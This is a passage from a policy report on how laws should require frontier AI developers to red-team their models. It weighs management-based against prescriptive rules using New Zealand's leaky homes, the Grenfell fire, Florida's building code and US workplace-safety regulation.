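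Coglianese and Lazer see risks in both vague and very detailed duties. A vague duty is hard to enforce fairly, because neither the firm nor the inspector can be sure what counts as reasonable, and a sympathetic inspector can resolve every doubt in the firm's favour. A very detailed duty is easier to check, but it removes the flexibility that is the reason to choose a management-based rule. Version 3 of the red-teaming clause is more vague than detailed. An inspector could easily confirm that a developer had given reasons for its choice of testers, but would find it much harder to judge whether the reasons were good.

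Regulators often compromise by combining a general binding rule with detailed non-binding guidance. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for fish processors, who may depart from its guidance if they can show scientifically that their own controls are adequate. Article 55 of the EU AI Act and the Act's voluntary Code of Practice work similarly. However, firms may come to treat the guidance as compulsory and so lose the flexibility in practice.

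### Where red-teaming belongs

Choosing how to attack a frontier model belongs in the bottom right cell of the grid. Attack methods and safeguards change quickly, so a method fixed in law could soon be out of date. The harm is also hard to measure, because a catastrophe may never have happened and a test's attack success rate is an uncertain proxy for what a determined attacker could achieve.

Frontier developers vary less than chemical plants, since they all train large neural networks and many sell access to them in similar ways. But one protocol may still not suit every model. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that the best way to elicit abilities can differ significantly between models.

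A red-teaming law also covers more than the choice of attacks. Coglianese and Lazer note that regulators can analyse the parts of a problem separately, and doing so for red-teaming gives a more mixed answer:

| Part of the duty | Similar across developers and stable? | Result cheap to measure? | Rule that could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping test logs and reporting incidents | Mostly | Yes | Prescriptive |
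| Refusing a fixed list of harmful requests | Mostly | Yes | Performance-based |
| Choosing attacks and elicitation methods | No | No | Management-based |
| Resisting new jailbreaks | No | Partly | Management-based, perhaps with a performance target |

China's refusal test is an example of the second row, although providers there write their own questions. The third row is the core of red-teaming, and a detailed statutory method looks least suitable for it.

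### A handful of developers

Coglianese and Lazer developed their theory from industries with thousands of sites. The US chemical process safety rule alone covered more than 25,000 facilities. By contrast, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 applies to about five to eight companies.

Coglianese and Lazer treat a large number of firms as a sign that the firms differ, and as a reason not to have officials approve every plan in advance. Neither point matters much when there are only eight companies. A regulator could study each developer's models, approve its testing plan before a release and keep staff on site. Coglianese and Lazer also see more value in early involvement by regulators when a good plan is hard to define beforehand, or when firms are tempted to treat planning as a formality. Both conditions seem likely with red-teaming.

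Others have proposed supervision of this kind. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation, calls for a dedicated team to examine each developer's safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

The case for a management-based rule still holds when there are few developers, because their small number does not make harm easier to measure or slow changes in attack methods. But the government can supervise compliance much more closely when there are few developers. It can also tailor requirements, since an official who knew one model well could ask for a particular test of that model without imposing it on every developer.

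Close supervision helps only if the supervisors have the right expertise. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant it oversaw, yet Coglianese and Lazer report that they could assess only whether a plant carried out its plan, not how the plan was designed. Schuett and colleagues assumed in 2024 that AI regulators had limited expertise and limited access to information. ARI, by contrast, expects that government can sustain deep expertise but may struggle with the volume of examinations as developers, fine-tuned models and AI agents multiply.

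### Arguments for flexible rules

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, argue that management-based rules are probably the only kind that can work for foundation models, general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. They compare such a model to a Swiss army knife that can change the shape of its own blades. Neither the model's developer nor a regulator can list every use in advance, and small changes in training data or hardware can alter how the model behaves. They conclude that officials could not realistically specify how to build a safe model.

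Performance tests can work for a model with one narrow job, such as checking legal citations, but Coglianese and Crum doubt that they suit models with many uses. For example, a restaurant might use a model to send orders to the kitchen and later let it answer customers' questions about allergens. A test of order-taking would not cover the much more serious risk of a wrong answer about allergens. Companies can also learn to score well on a test without doing much about the underlying problem. A management-based rule would instead require developers to keep looking for new risks, using practices such as red-teaming and auditing.

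This argument is stronger for AI in general than for red-teaming aimed at a few severe harms. A regulator concerned about biological weapons only has to foresee the ways a model could help someone make one. That is still difficult, but the list is much shorter than a list of everything people might do with the model. The more serious objection to a performance test here is that the risk is hard to measure.

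In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum accept some fixed rules. They agree that a law might require a chatbot to give details of a crisis hotline when a user asks for instructions on self-harm, because both the risk and a suitable response are well defined. They would also have regulators supervise some companies more strictly. If a particular kind of model or training had caused known problems, the regulator might require more frequent monitoring or itself approve the company's plan.

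They also see value in outside review of a company's plan. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian on a dark road in Arizona. They suggest that a regulator or auditor reviewing the company's plan might have recommended more testing at night and so averted the crash.

Coglianese had earlier acknowledged, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, that even companies that take their duties under management-based rules seriously at first may let them become routine paperwork. He also noted that the evidence for the long-term effect of these rules is less clear.

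Schuett and colleagues reach a similar position by asking how specific each requirement should be, on a scale from broad principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", to detailed rules. They set an upper limit on detail based on how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what conduct would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely companies' interests match the public's.

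They then ask whether the legislature, a regulator or a body that writes voluntary standards should supply the detail. The answer depends on who has the expertise, how often the details will need updating and how hard that is, whose interests are closest to the public's, and whether the body that delegates the work can oversee the one that does it.

Schuett and colleagues' recommendations vary across the nine safety practices they consider. They favour quite specific rules on reporting information to the government, because it is fairly clear what officials should ask for and companies may have reasons to withhold it. For evaluations and red-teaming, they recommend keeping requirements broad at every level, even in voluntary standards, because the science is young and a detailed protocol could quickly become obsolete. Companies also have the best technical staff and know which elicitation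 techniques work on their own models.

A broad requirement can still specify some things. Schuett and colleagues describe a middle option that would name evaluations and red-teaming, indicate which capabilities to test, involve independent third parties and require the results to inform deployment decisions. Article 55 and the EU Code together come close to this. Schuett and colleagues also suggest that a standards body could set an objective for safeguards against misuse, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaking, without dictating the technique. Such a performance-based rule would need a reliable way to measure resistance.

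Schuett and colleagues want close oversight alongside the broad principles, and they want governments to build expertise urgently. They expect rules to become more specific as best practices emerge. They also say that a more rule-based approach might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong, including the assumption that developers are best placed to improve safety methods. US nuclear regulation moved the other way, from specific rules towards broader principles, but its regulators started with more relevant expertise than the industry.

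### The case for firmer rules

Supporters of firmer rules start from the premise that market pressure leads developers to invest too little in safety, and Schuett and colleagues share that premise. ARI concludes that if companies can define safety on their own terms, there are no standards. It accepts that developers have the deepest technical knowledge and should contribute to the standards, but wants the government to write them.

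Under ARI's blueprint, every developer's framework would have to meet federal minimum standards. The regulator would review these standards periodically and could not relax them in a way that reduced safety. Government examiners would check whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. Accredited private bodies might eventually take over some of the compliance checks, but the government would always judge adequacy itself.

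Rules can be firmer in this sense without prescribing the test. ARI would have each developer explain how it tests for each risk, including by red-teaming, and why its methods are sufficient. The developer would also set the thresholds at which it must respond and the conditions for stopping development or deployment. This approach is still mostly management-based, and differs from the state laws mainly in that an official could reject the explanation.

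Coglianese and Lazer's model gives this proposal some support. They argue that where companies lack the incentive to plan well or to act, a regulator must be able to evaluate both the planning and the action. If it cannot evaluate the planning, companies are likely to choose plans that minimise their own costs. A minimum standard would also give an auditor something to check besides the company's own promises.

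Opponents of firmer rules reply that nobody knows enough to set the standard. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's reliance on disclosure and incident reports because the field lacks agreed standards on dangerous behaviour, and argues that the reports will give lawmakers the information to write better rules later. Schuett and colleagues add that detailed rules would give developers less reason to invent better safety methods and might encourage them to exploit loopholes, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests.

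State legislatures have mostly chosen the modest approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed while bills that mirrored industry practice had become law. This is evidence of what legislatures will pass, not of which bills would have made models safer.

The objection that nobody knows enough is also stronger against a fixed protocol than against a power to reject poor plans. An official can see that two days of testing by people with no relevant expertise is inadequate without knowing the best way to red-team a model. Schuett and colleagues themselves assume that regulators are better at assessing companies' practices than at writing detailed rules.

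But a regulator that can reject plans needs to publish its criteria, or developers cannot know what will satisfy it. ARI says the Trump administration already regularly blocks frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria.

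## What happened when building codes set goals instead of methods?

A regulator that can reject a company's safety plan must decide what counts as good enough. Building regulators have faced this problem for decades. Layton notes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that New Zealand, Britain, Japan and Australia all moved to performance-based building codes at around the same time. Tens of thousands of homes in New Zealand later leaked and rotted, and in London in 2017 a fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower and killed 72 people. In both cases the law set a sensible goal, but the people who decided whether a product met it had poor evidence, a commercial interest or both.

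### How a performance-based code works

New Zealand's Building Code has 38 technical clauses. Most have three levels, according to *How the Building Code works*, a guide from MBIE, the ministry that oversees the code. The first level, the objective, is a social aim taken from the Building Act. The functional requirement states what the building must do to serve that aim, such as give people "reasonable and adequate access". The performance criteria state what the building must achieve, and a building that meets them also satisfies the other two levels.

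The easiest way for a builder to show compliance is to follow an acceptable solution, a published set of materials and construction details. The builder can also use a verification method, which is a published test or calculation. If the builder follows either one, the local building authority must accept the result. Any other design is an alternative solution, and MBIE's *Alternative solutions for compliance with the Building Code* explains that the builder must show directly that the design meets the performance criteria. Under the 1991 Act, the evidence could include tests, expert advice and comparisons with the published solutions.

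A builder who needs a beam to hold up a floor could take the size of a timber beam from a published table, calculate it with a published formula, or use a new composite material and present test results for its strength. The first option gives a small firm the certainty of a prescriptive rule, and the third allows invention.

An engineer can prove that a new design is equivalent only if the criterion is clear. For example, the engineer can compare the load a new beam will bear with the load the code requires. If the code requires only that something be "adequate", an official has to decide what that means before looking at the evidence.

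### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's earlier rules prescribed how to build, and the industry had complained since the late 1970s that they were heavy-handed. The Building Act 1991 replaced them to encourage innovation and efficiency, and the new code took effect on 1 January 1993. The Act also allowed private certifiers to compete with local councils in approving and inspecting buildings.

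From the mid-1990s, developers built many homes in a Mediterranean style, with smooth plastered walls, balconies and no eaves. They fixed the cladding over timber frames, often without a cavity to let water drain, and from 1995 they often used untreated timber. Rain got in at the joints and was trapped, and some frames rotted within two years.

Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) point out in *Weathertight buildings* that the industry adopted the new style and the untreated timber separately and for different reasons. Each change removed a defence against water, and nobody foresaw their combined effect.

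The code required roofs and exterior walls to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness, or damage to building elements". It did not specify how much dampness was undue. In 2002 the national regulator, the Building Industry Authority, appointed an inquiry into the leaks. The inquiry's *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (2002) found that the verification method for the cladding, windows and doors of houses was nine lines long. Most of those lines referred to a standard weathertightness test, which was optional because a builder could always propose an alternative solution.

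The acceptable solution did not help much either. A defence of the code in the trade magazine Building Today concedes that the original version barely covered three types of wall cladding and did not effectively cover windows. It says the code's drafters expected architects to design anything more complex themselves, using the performance criteria.

Unlike the moisture clause, the clause on structural strength had detailed acceptable solutions and detailed criteria for judging alternatives. The Overview Group heard that officials found the moisture clause too vague to administer and so put more of their checking into structure and similar subjects.

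### Who approved the cladding

The Act provided a demanding way to approve new products. A supplier would obtain an independent technical appraisal and then apply to the Building Industry Authority for accreditation, which councils and certifiers had to accept. By 2002 the Authority had accredited only 11 products, none of them cladding. Some cladding suppliers had applied, but they gave the Authority too little information and did not pursue their applications.

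They had little reason to, because councils and private certifiers were accepting the appraisals alone. The main appraiser was BRANZ, the industry's research association, which had appraised about 26 cladding systems. The Overview Group knew of no specific tests of whether these systems kept water out, and the appraisals it reviewed did not mention the standard weathertightness test. Some certificates said a product would "meet, or contribute to meeting" the code. The group thought this wording removed any assurance the certificate might have given.

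Officials only had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that a building complied, and the law did not require them to inspect it. Most came from building trades, and the group did not think they could be expected to have the skills to review every alternative solution. Some councils also judged their staff by how quickly they issued consents. The group concluded that it had become too easy to get alternative solutions approved for cladding, although designers complained that getting alternative solutions approved was hard.

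The national regulator was slow to notice the problem. North Shore City Council argued in court that the Authority had judged its inspection processes sound in 1995 but strongly criticised the same practices in 2003. The courts decided that the Authority had little or no legal liability for the crisis, according to *The BIA and leaky buildings*. Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report* records that the Authority's chairman did apologise to the responsible minister for not telling him about the problem sooner.

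### The cost, and who paid

The accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes had leaked. Its central forecast was 42,000 homes, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. Easton (2010) calculated in *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* that this cost equalled 6 per cent of New Zealand's annual output, and that the highest estimate, NZ$33 billion, equalled 18 per cent.

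Some of the damage took decades to appear. Mosley (2025), in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*, describes a complex of 61 townhouses built in Auckland in about 2000. Private inspectors had approved it on the council's behalf. In 2024 it turned out to have systemic defects, and some of its structure had decayed so badly that residents had to be kept away. The price of a unit fell from NZ$850,000 to about NZ$420,000. The owners could not sue because the law allows claims only within ten years of the original mistake.

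In a 2003 article on the leaks, the political scientist Peter May identified weak accountability as the problem. He thought the problems would also have arisen under the old prescriptive rules, "but very likely would have been identified and addressed before becoming a crisis" (quoted in Layton). In *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (2007), he found similar shortfalls in the regulation of building and fire safety, food and nuclear power, and warned that they could allow subtle forms of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

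In New Zealand, it was often unclear who was responsible for a building. Layton reports that, according to a 2009 government review, many designers thought complying with the code was the builder's job, while builders thought it was the council's. Developers could also liquidate their companies after finishing a project. Councils were often the only party left to sue, so ratepayers, and later taxpayers, bore much of the cost.

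The commission that designed the new system had proposed a compulsory guarantee scheme for houses, but the government left it out. The Overview Group thought the scheme would have gone a long way towards solving the accountability problem, according to extracts from the final section of its report that Laxon published in the *New Zealand Herald*.

### Would the old rules have been better?

North America had similar leaks under different systems of regulation. The Overview Group cited a report that more than half of the 800 low-rise condominium complexes built in Vancouver between 1980 and 1995 had leaked. Vancouver first tried revised guidelines, then in 1996 halted most use of one type of cladding. From 1997, North Carolina required that type to have internal drainage. These cases support May's view that a prescriptive code would not have prevented the leaks, though it might have made them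 easier to stop.

Layton also questions whether New Zealand lost out overall from the change in its code. He converts the NZ$11.3 billion into 1991 prices and discounts it, because most of the repairs came years later. He then subtracts tax and the cost of leaks that would probably have happened anyway, and adds an allowance for other buildings, which leaves about NZ$1.4 billion. Builders completed work worth NZ$77 billion between 1993 and 2005, so the new code would have covered that cost if it had made them about 1.8 per cent more productive.

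This calculation favours the code. Layton discounts the cost of repairs but not the value of the building work. If he had treated both the same way, the necessary gain would have been about 3.5 per cent, assuming the work was spread evenly over the period. He also leaves out harm to health, which he could not quantify. He has no measurement of how much productivity rose, so he shows only that a net benefit was possible.

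Parliament replaced the Act in 2004. Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010) describes the new regime as "still performance-based but more conservative". Councils now need accreditation to approve buildings. Private organisations can also apply, but Layton (2011) reported that none had obtained it. BRANZ (2020) reported that several recent studies had still found leaks in houses less than ten years old.

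### Grenfell Tower

England's rule on external walls was also brief. Requirement B4(1) of the Building Regulations said that they must adequately resist the spread of fire. The official guidance, Approved Document B, explained how to comply. Kingspan (2020), an insulation manufacturer, listed the options for insulated cladding in its evidence to the public inquiry into the fire:

| Route | What a designer had to do | Closest New Zealand equivalent |
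|---|---|---|
| Linear | Use insulation that was non-combustible or of limited combustibility | Acceptable solution |
| Large-scale test | Have the whole wall system pass a BS 8414 fire test | Verification method |
| Fire engineering | Have an engineer assess the whole building | Alternative solution |
| Desktop study | Have an expert predict the result from earlier tests | Alternative solution |

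The last route came from industry guidance rather than Approved Document B. Approved Document B also accepted a Class 0 rating for a tall building's outer surface. Laboratories awarded this rating based on small-scale tests, which could not show how a complete wall would burn.

In a BS 8414 test, a laboratory builds a complete section of wall, lights a fire at its base and measures the temperatures higher up. SMART's *Kingspan and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry* (2021), a trade union's critical account of the company, describes the version for cladding over masonry. A test result applies only to the combination of components tested, because a different panel, cavity or fire barrier could change how the wall burns.

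The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), part of its Phase 2 report, focuses on one cladding panel and two insulation products. The panel, Reynobond 55 PE, consisted of 3 millimetres of polyethylene between two thin sheets of aluminium and was the main reason the fire spread so fast. The walls of the tower did not comply with B4(1).

Arconic, which made the panel, had obtained a Class 0 rating in 1997 for an earlier product with a different core and coating. In July 2006 its UK sales representative warned senior colleagues that the company had given customers certificates for products other than the ones it was selling, to see whether the customers would accept them. Arconic then arranged tests, but on two other panels.

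Arconic already had test results for Reynobond 55 PE itself. In December 2004 a French laboratory had tested it as flat panels fixed with rivets and as folded "cassettes" hung on rails, the two forms contractors used. The cassette form, which was used on Grenfell Tower, performed far worse, and Arconic concealed this from the UK market.

In 2008 the British Board of Agrément, a commercial certification body, issued a certificate for the panel. In April 2014 Arconic sent the certificate to the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower, which passed it on to the main contractor and the architect. The Inquiry found that such certificates had become "a powerful marketing tool".

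Two insulation makers misused the large-scale test. Celotex, which supplied most of the tower's insulation, passed a BS 8414 test in 2014 with fire-resisting boards added to the wall at a critical point. It left the boards out of its description of the test and marketed the insulation for tall buildings. Kingspan relied for years on a single 2005 test to sell its K15 insulation for tall buildings generally, even though it had since changed the product and later tests had gone badly. The refurbishment used very little K15, but the Inquiry concluded that the way Kingspan tested and marketed it had encouraged unethical practices in the supply of insulation for high-rise buildings.

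Kingspan argued that the designers of the refurbishment had followed none of the four routes. The company had an interest in blaming them, and even if it was right, that would not excuse how it sold K15. But Kingspan did point to a separate problem, because even honest tests of each product would not have shown how the tower's particular wall would burn unless someone had also tested or properly assessed that wall.

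In 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the external walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall. It kept the functional requirement but added a prescriptive rule for the most dangerous case.

### Florida's stricter code

The best statistical evidence for a strict code comes from Florida. Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes there in 1992 and put 11 insurance companies out of business, according to The Journalist's Resource. It also exposed decades of inadequate building methods in the state. In response, Florida adopted a statewide building code in 2001 that was among the strictest in the country. The code took effect in 2002.

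Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, used data on insurance policies, claims and payments across the state from 2001 to 2010 to compare wind damage to homes built before and after the change. According to BRINK's *Building for Disaster*, homes built to the new code suffered 53 per cent less damage, or 72 per cent less when their lower likelihood of a claim is included. If the two effects multiply, the newer homes had about 40 per cent fewer claims.

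Simmons and colleagues estimated that the code prevented $6 of losses for every $1 it added to building costs and paid for itself in about eight years. Wharton (2019) later summarized the research and gave a range of $2 to $8.

The study compares a strict statewide code with the weaker rules and practices that preceded it, so these large effects do not show that prescriptive codes work better than performance-based ones. Florida's code is also partly performance-based, since it requires windows in the most exposed areas to pass an impact test or have protection. The newer homes were less than ten years old during the study, so newer roofs and fittings could explain some of their advantage. Insured wind losses are unusually easy to measure, which would have helped a performance-based rule too.

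Enforcement also mattered in Florida. Wharton reports that strong and well-enforced local codes reduced losses further, beyond the effect of the statewide code.

### The rule or its enforcement?

There is less evidence that performance-based codes work well, and none of it is as strong as the Florida study. Some comes from New Zealand itself. The Overview Group said that most buildings there were weathertight and large housing companies using standard designs generally avoided the leaks. It found no comparable crisis in structural strength, which came under the same Act and the same officials. According to Scoop's *Final Section of the “Hunn Report” released*, the group judged that the Act was fundamentally sound but needed revision.

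The contrast between structure and moisture suggests that setting a goal was not in itself the mistake. The structure clause specified what evidence officials should expect, while the moisture clause left that to their judgment. The two cases also differed in other ways, since engineers have long known how to calculate loads and the new claddings were unfamiliar. That difference is also a reason to be careful about setting a broad goal for something that few people know how to test.

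Defenders of the code blame enforcement. Building Today argues that no leaky building complied with the code, which is true almost by definition, because the code required walls to keep out damaging water. Such a rule can still be of little use to an official who has to approve a wall before anyone knows whether it will leak. The vague criterion made poor certification more likely, so blaming enforcement overlaps with blaming the code.

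The Grenfell fire is harder to blame on the lack of a test, because England had a demanding one. But designers could use other routes to compliance, and manufacturers could choose which wall to test, withhold bad results and apply a good result to other walls. Certification bodies and buyers then relied on the paperwork. A more prescriptive rule might have kept the panels off the tower, as the later ban would have done, but it would still have depended on honest information about what the panels contained and how they burned.

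### What this means for red-teaming

A law that requires an AI model's safeguards to be "adequate" would resemble New Zealand's moisture clause. If the law does not specify what evidence is enough, whoever certifies the model will in effect set the standard. The EU's Code of Practice and the Illinois audits have a similar gap, since both let developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

A regulator could publish one red-teaming protocol as an acceptable solution and let developers propose others. It would have to say what makes another method equivalent. For example, a developer using automated attackers might have to show that these found at least as many deliberately planted weaknesses as the human testers in the official protocol. Without such a comparison, the developer could hire an expert to say that its method was just as good, much as cladding suppliers obtained appraisals in New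 Zealand.

Any certificate should also state exactly what the testers attacked, including the model version, its safeguards and the form customers receive. A certificate for Claude Fable, for example, should not cover Claude Mythos, which has different safeguards. A developer that retrains the model or relaxes a filter should not be able to keep relying on the old result, the way Arconic kept relying on its 1997 test.

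Developers should have to disclose every test they run, including those they abandon, and the rule should specify what happens after a failure. The European fire test that Arconic used had a fixed procedure for retesting. The laboratory tested at least three samples and averaged the results. If the average was too poor, it could test two more, discard the best and worst of the five results and average the rest. A developer that could keep hiring new red teams until one found nothing would face a much easier test. Other industries have gamed their tests too, which is a concern if red-teaming is used as a pass mark.

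The choice of certifier matters as much as the protocol. New Zealand's officials lacked the expertise to question an appraisal, and British certification bodies sold their services to the manufacturers whose products they assessed. An AI auditor could easily have both problems, since few people know how to red-team a frontier model and many of them work for developers or depend on developers for access. A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the auditor, charging the developer for the audit, and repeating some tests without warning.

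## What happened when workplaces had to manage their own hazards?

Workplaces are harder to regulate with a fixed code than buildings are, because workplace hazards change whenever a firm buys a machine, hires a worker or alters a process. Since the 1970s many governments have required employers to find and control their own hazards, much as most Western AI laws now require developers to manage their own risks. The best studies suggest that these duties can somewhat reduce ordinary injuries and pollution, particularly when firms do more than write a plan. Far less evidence exists on whether they prevent rare disasters, which are the main concern of the AI laws.

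### From detailed rules to general duties

Britain used to regulate workplace dangers through separate laws for factories, mines, shops and other premises. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens, who had run the National Coal Board, concluded that there was too much law and that it encouraged people to leave safety to the inspectors. The committee wanted the people who create the risks and the people who work with those risks to be mainly responsible for safety.

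Parliament largely accepted this in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The Act requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable" and requires most of them to have a written safety policy. Regulations that took effect in 1993 added an explicit duty to assess risks. In the National Academies' grid, the 1974 duty to protect workers is a general duty, and the risk assessment requirement is management-based. Deaths at work in Britain fell steeply after 1974, but mining and heavy manufacturing also shrank, so the decline does not show how much the Act contributed.

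The United States relied more on detailed rules. Its Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) mostly enforces standards for particular hazards, such as unguarded machines and slippery floors. A draft study for the research organisation RAND, *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2011), describes a drawback of each approach. Detailed standards may fail to engage a firm's managers in safety more broadly. A system based on risk assessment requires the regulator to trust firms more, and an untrustworthy firm may evade its duties for longer.

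OSHA made an exception for dangerous chemicals, and California made a much broader one for nearly all its employers.

### How process safety management works

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. US regulators began looking for new ways to prevent such accidents, and in 1992 OSHA adopted its process safety management rule. The rule applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic, flammable, reactive or explosive chemicals.

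The table sets out four main steps, with an invented example of a plant that stores chlorine:

| Step | What the firm must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Work out what could go wrong in each process and how to prevent it | The tank could overfill if its level gauge stuck, so the plant adds a separate alarm |
| Operating procedures | Write instructions for normal running and emergencies, and make them available to workers | Operators test the alarm before each delivery and know which valve to close if it sounds |
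| Management of change | Consider the effect on safety before changing chemicals, equipment or procedures | Before fitting a faster pump, the plant checks that operators would still have time to close the valve |
| Compliance audit | Check every three years whether the site is following the rule | The audit finds that operators skip the alarm test on busy days, and the plant corrects this |

The hazard analysis is the core of the rule. According to Coglianese and Lazer, a firm must analyse each process separately and rank the processes by factors such as how many workers an accident could affect and any earlier incidents. It must then identify existing and possible controls, such as monitoring devices, early warning systems, training or safety equipment.

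Management of change matters because a small alteration can make a safe process dangerous. In the example, the faster pump might work perfectly but leave operators too little time to react. The rule exempts like-for-like replacements, but for other changes the firm must update its procedures and train the affected workers before restarting the process. Paragraph (d) of Version 3 above imposes a similar duty.

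The firm must also certify its operating procedures every year. It can do the audit required every three years itself, whereas the Illinois AI law requires an independent auditor. The Environmental Protection Agency's chemical accident rule overlaps with OSHA's but protects people who live near the plants. The agency can send inspectors unannounced and has experimented with outside auditors, including engineers who work for insurers.

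### Did chemical plants become safer?

The figure most favourable to these rules is weak evidence. Coglianese and Lazer report that damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997, but this is another of their before-and-after comparisons. OSHA adopted its rule halfway through that period, and the Environmental Protection Agency did not adopt its version until 1996. Chemical companies also had their own reasons to improve safety after Bhopal.

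Coglianese and Lazer add that people generally accept that the rules improved safety practices, and that both industry and unions support them. This suggests that firms changed their practices, but it does not show how many accidents they avoided.

Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that Paul Kleindorfer studied nearly 2,000 chemical accidents at more than 15,000 facilities and found that economic, regulatory and community factors all affected accident and injury rates. To isolate the rule's effect, a study would need to compare similar plants with and without it, which is difficult when a national rule covers every plant that holds enough of a listed chemical.

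### California's rule for every employer

Since July 1991, California has required every employer to have an injury and illness prevention programme. The programme must name the people responsible for safety and explain how the employer will communicate with workers, find and correct hazards, investigate injuries and provide training. The rule does not set a maximum injury rate.

Employers risked little by ignoring the requirement. The state's inspectorate, Cal/OSHA, visited about 8,000 to 10,000 of more than 700,000 workplaces a year. A firm caught without a written programme paid an average penalty of $150, according to EHS Today's *Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA’s I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries* (2012), an account of the final RAND report. Even in manufacturing, where inspections were most frequent, a firm's chance of being inspected never exceeded 5 per cent a year. The expected penalty was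 therefore at most $7.50 a year, far less than the cost of writing a serious plan. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, this is a very small P1, so firms that did not already expect to benefit from planning had almost no reason to start.

Mendeloff and his RAND team matched inspection records with three sets of data on injuries or insurance claims. They asked whether firms that broke the rule had worse safety records beforehand, and whether those records improved after an inspector cited the firm. They separately analysed inspections that followed accidents, because a serious accident often leads an employer to improve safety anyway.

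The clearest results concern what the inspector cited:

| Programme violation cited | Share of inspections | Safety record before the inspection | Injuries afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 75% | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| Only the duty to have a written programme | About 20% | Slightly better | No clear change |
| A specific duty, such as training or investigating injuries | About 5% | Worse | Down more than 20% within two years |

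The evidence that injuries fell comes from OSHA's injury data and a sample of 475 inspections not prompted by accidents. Failure to train workers was the violation most consistently linked to both a worse record beforehand and improvement afterwards.

This evidence has several weaknesses. If the citations had no effect, a result at least as strong as the average for the specific duties would still occur about 7 per cent of the time, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The researchers also found no effect in a second data set, injury reports sent to the state's workers' compensation system, but those reports had large gaps because employers faced no penalty for failing to send them.

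The inspectors did not choose at random which firms to cite. Workplaces with programme violations also had many more violations of other safety rules, so some of the later improvement may have come from repairing machines and floors rather than from better training or planning. The study left out construction and agriculture, two of the most dangerous industries, mainly because it lacked suitable data.

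Mendeloff and colleagues found no improvement in California's overall workplace death rate relative to other states after the rule took effect. They considered deaths the most reliable measure because firms can more easily leave lesser injuries unreported. The result makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

They also roughly estimated that, in the industries they studied, between 36 and 120 injuries a year were prevented at workplaces where inspectors cited the specific duties, depending on the size of the workplaces. The true total could be much higher, because many employers may have carried out the duties without a citation, but nobody knows how many did.

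### Did inspectors look past the paperwork?

Senior Cal/OSHA officials told the RAND team that inspectors often asked only whether an employer had a written programme. Mendeloff thought this was the most important reason for the rule's limited effect.

The results in the table are consistent with his view, since a missing document was a poor sign of danger. Firms without one had a slightly better injury record than other inspected firms, though the researchers suspected that this was partly because many of them were small, and small firms tend to under-report injuries. Firms without the document also had about twice as many safety violations as the others. Information about a firm's training was a better guide to where workers were getting hurt than whether it had the document.

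Len Welsh, who led Cal/OSHA from 2003 to 2011, rejected the criticism. "You can't draw from a study like that the inspector wasn't inspecting enough," he told Insurance Journal (2012). Welsh was defending an agency he had run, but he had a point about the statistics, which cover citations and injuries, not what inspectors did on site. The evidence that inspectors looked no further than the document came from interviews, including some with senior staff whom Welsh had made available to the researchers.

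The rule also had little influence on firms that inspectors had not yet visited. Employers usually complied after a citation, but inspectors found programme violations on first visits as often in 2007 as in 1993. Either many employers had never heard of the rule or the penalties did not worry them.

Cal/OSHA had a similar problem more than a decade later. *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health* (California State Auditor, 2025) examined 15 inspections that followed complaints. In seven, the inspector had cited no programme violation and the file contained no complete evaluation of the employer's programme. Three of the 15 inspections included only one interview, and in two of those the person interviewed was a manager.

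The California State Auditor describes a case in which a worker died and the inspector noted that unsafe operation of equipment was "common practice". But the file contained no evaluation of the employer's safety programme, and Cal/OSHA did not cite the employer over it. A few months later, the agency investigated another death at a different site of the same employer and did cite the employer over its programme.

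Some district managers replied that inspectors do analyse these programmes but do not always write the analysis down, and one said that checklists cannot capture a good analysis. That may be true, but without a written analysis nobody can check the inspectors' work. Cal/OSHA was also short of staff, with 32 per cent of its posts vacant in 2023–24. Nearly all the regional and district managers the auditor interviewed said that with enough staff they would have inspected more workplaces, and more thoroughly.

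Mendeloff and colleagues suggested a way to test a programme without relying on the document. An inspector who found an unguarded saw would still require a guard, but would also ask why the firm's programme had failed to prevent the hazard. British inspectors do much the same with an employer's risk assessment. Inspections would take longer, so Cal/OSHA could do fewer.

The RAND team saw more risk in abandoning detailed standards and inspecting only the employer's programme. Specific standards tell employers and workers what precautions to take. Inspectors find it hard to judge the quality of a training course or a hazard survey, and some employers could merely appear to comply. Officials will face the same difficulty when they judge a developer's own testing plan.

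### The effect of an inspection

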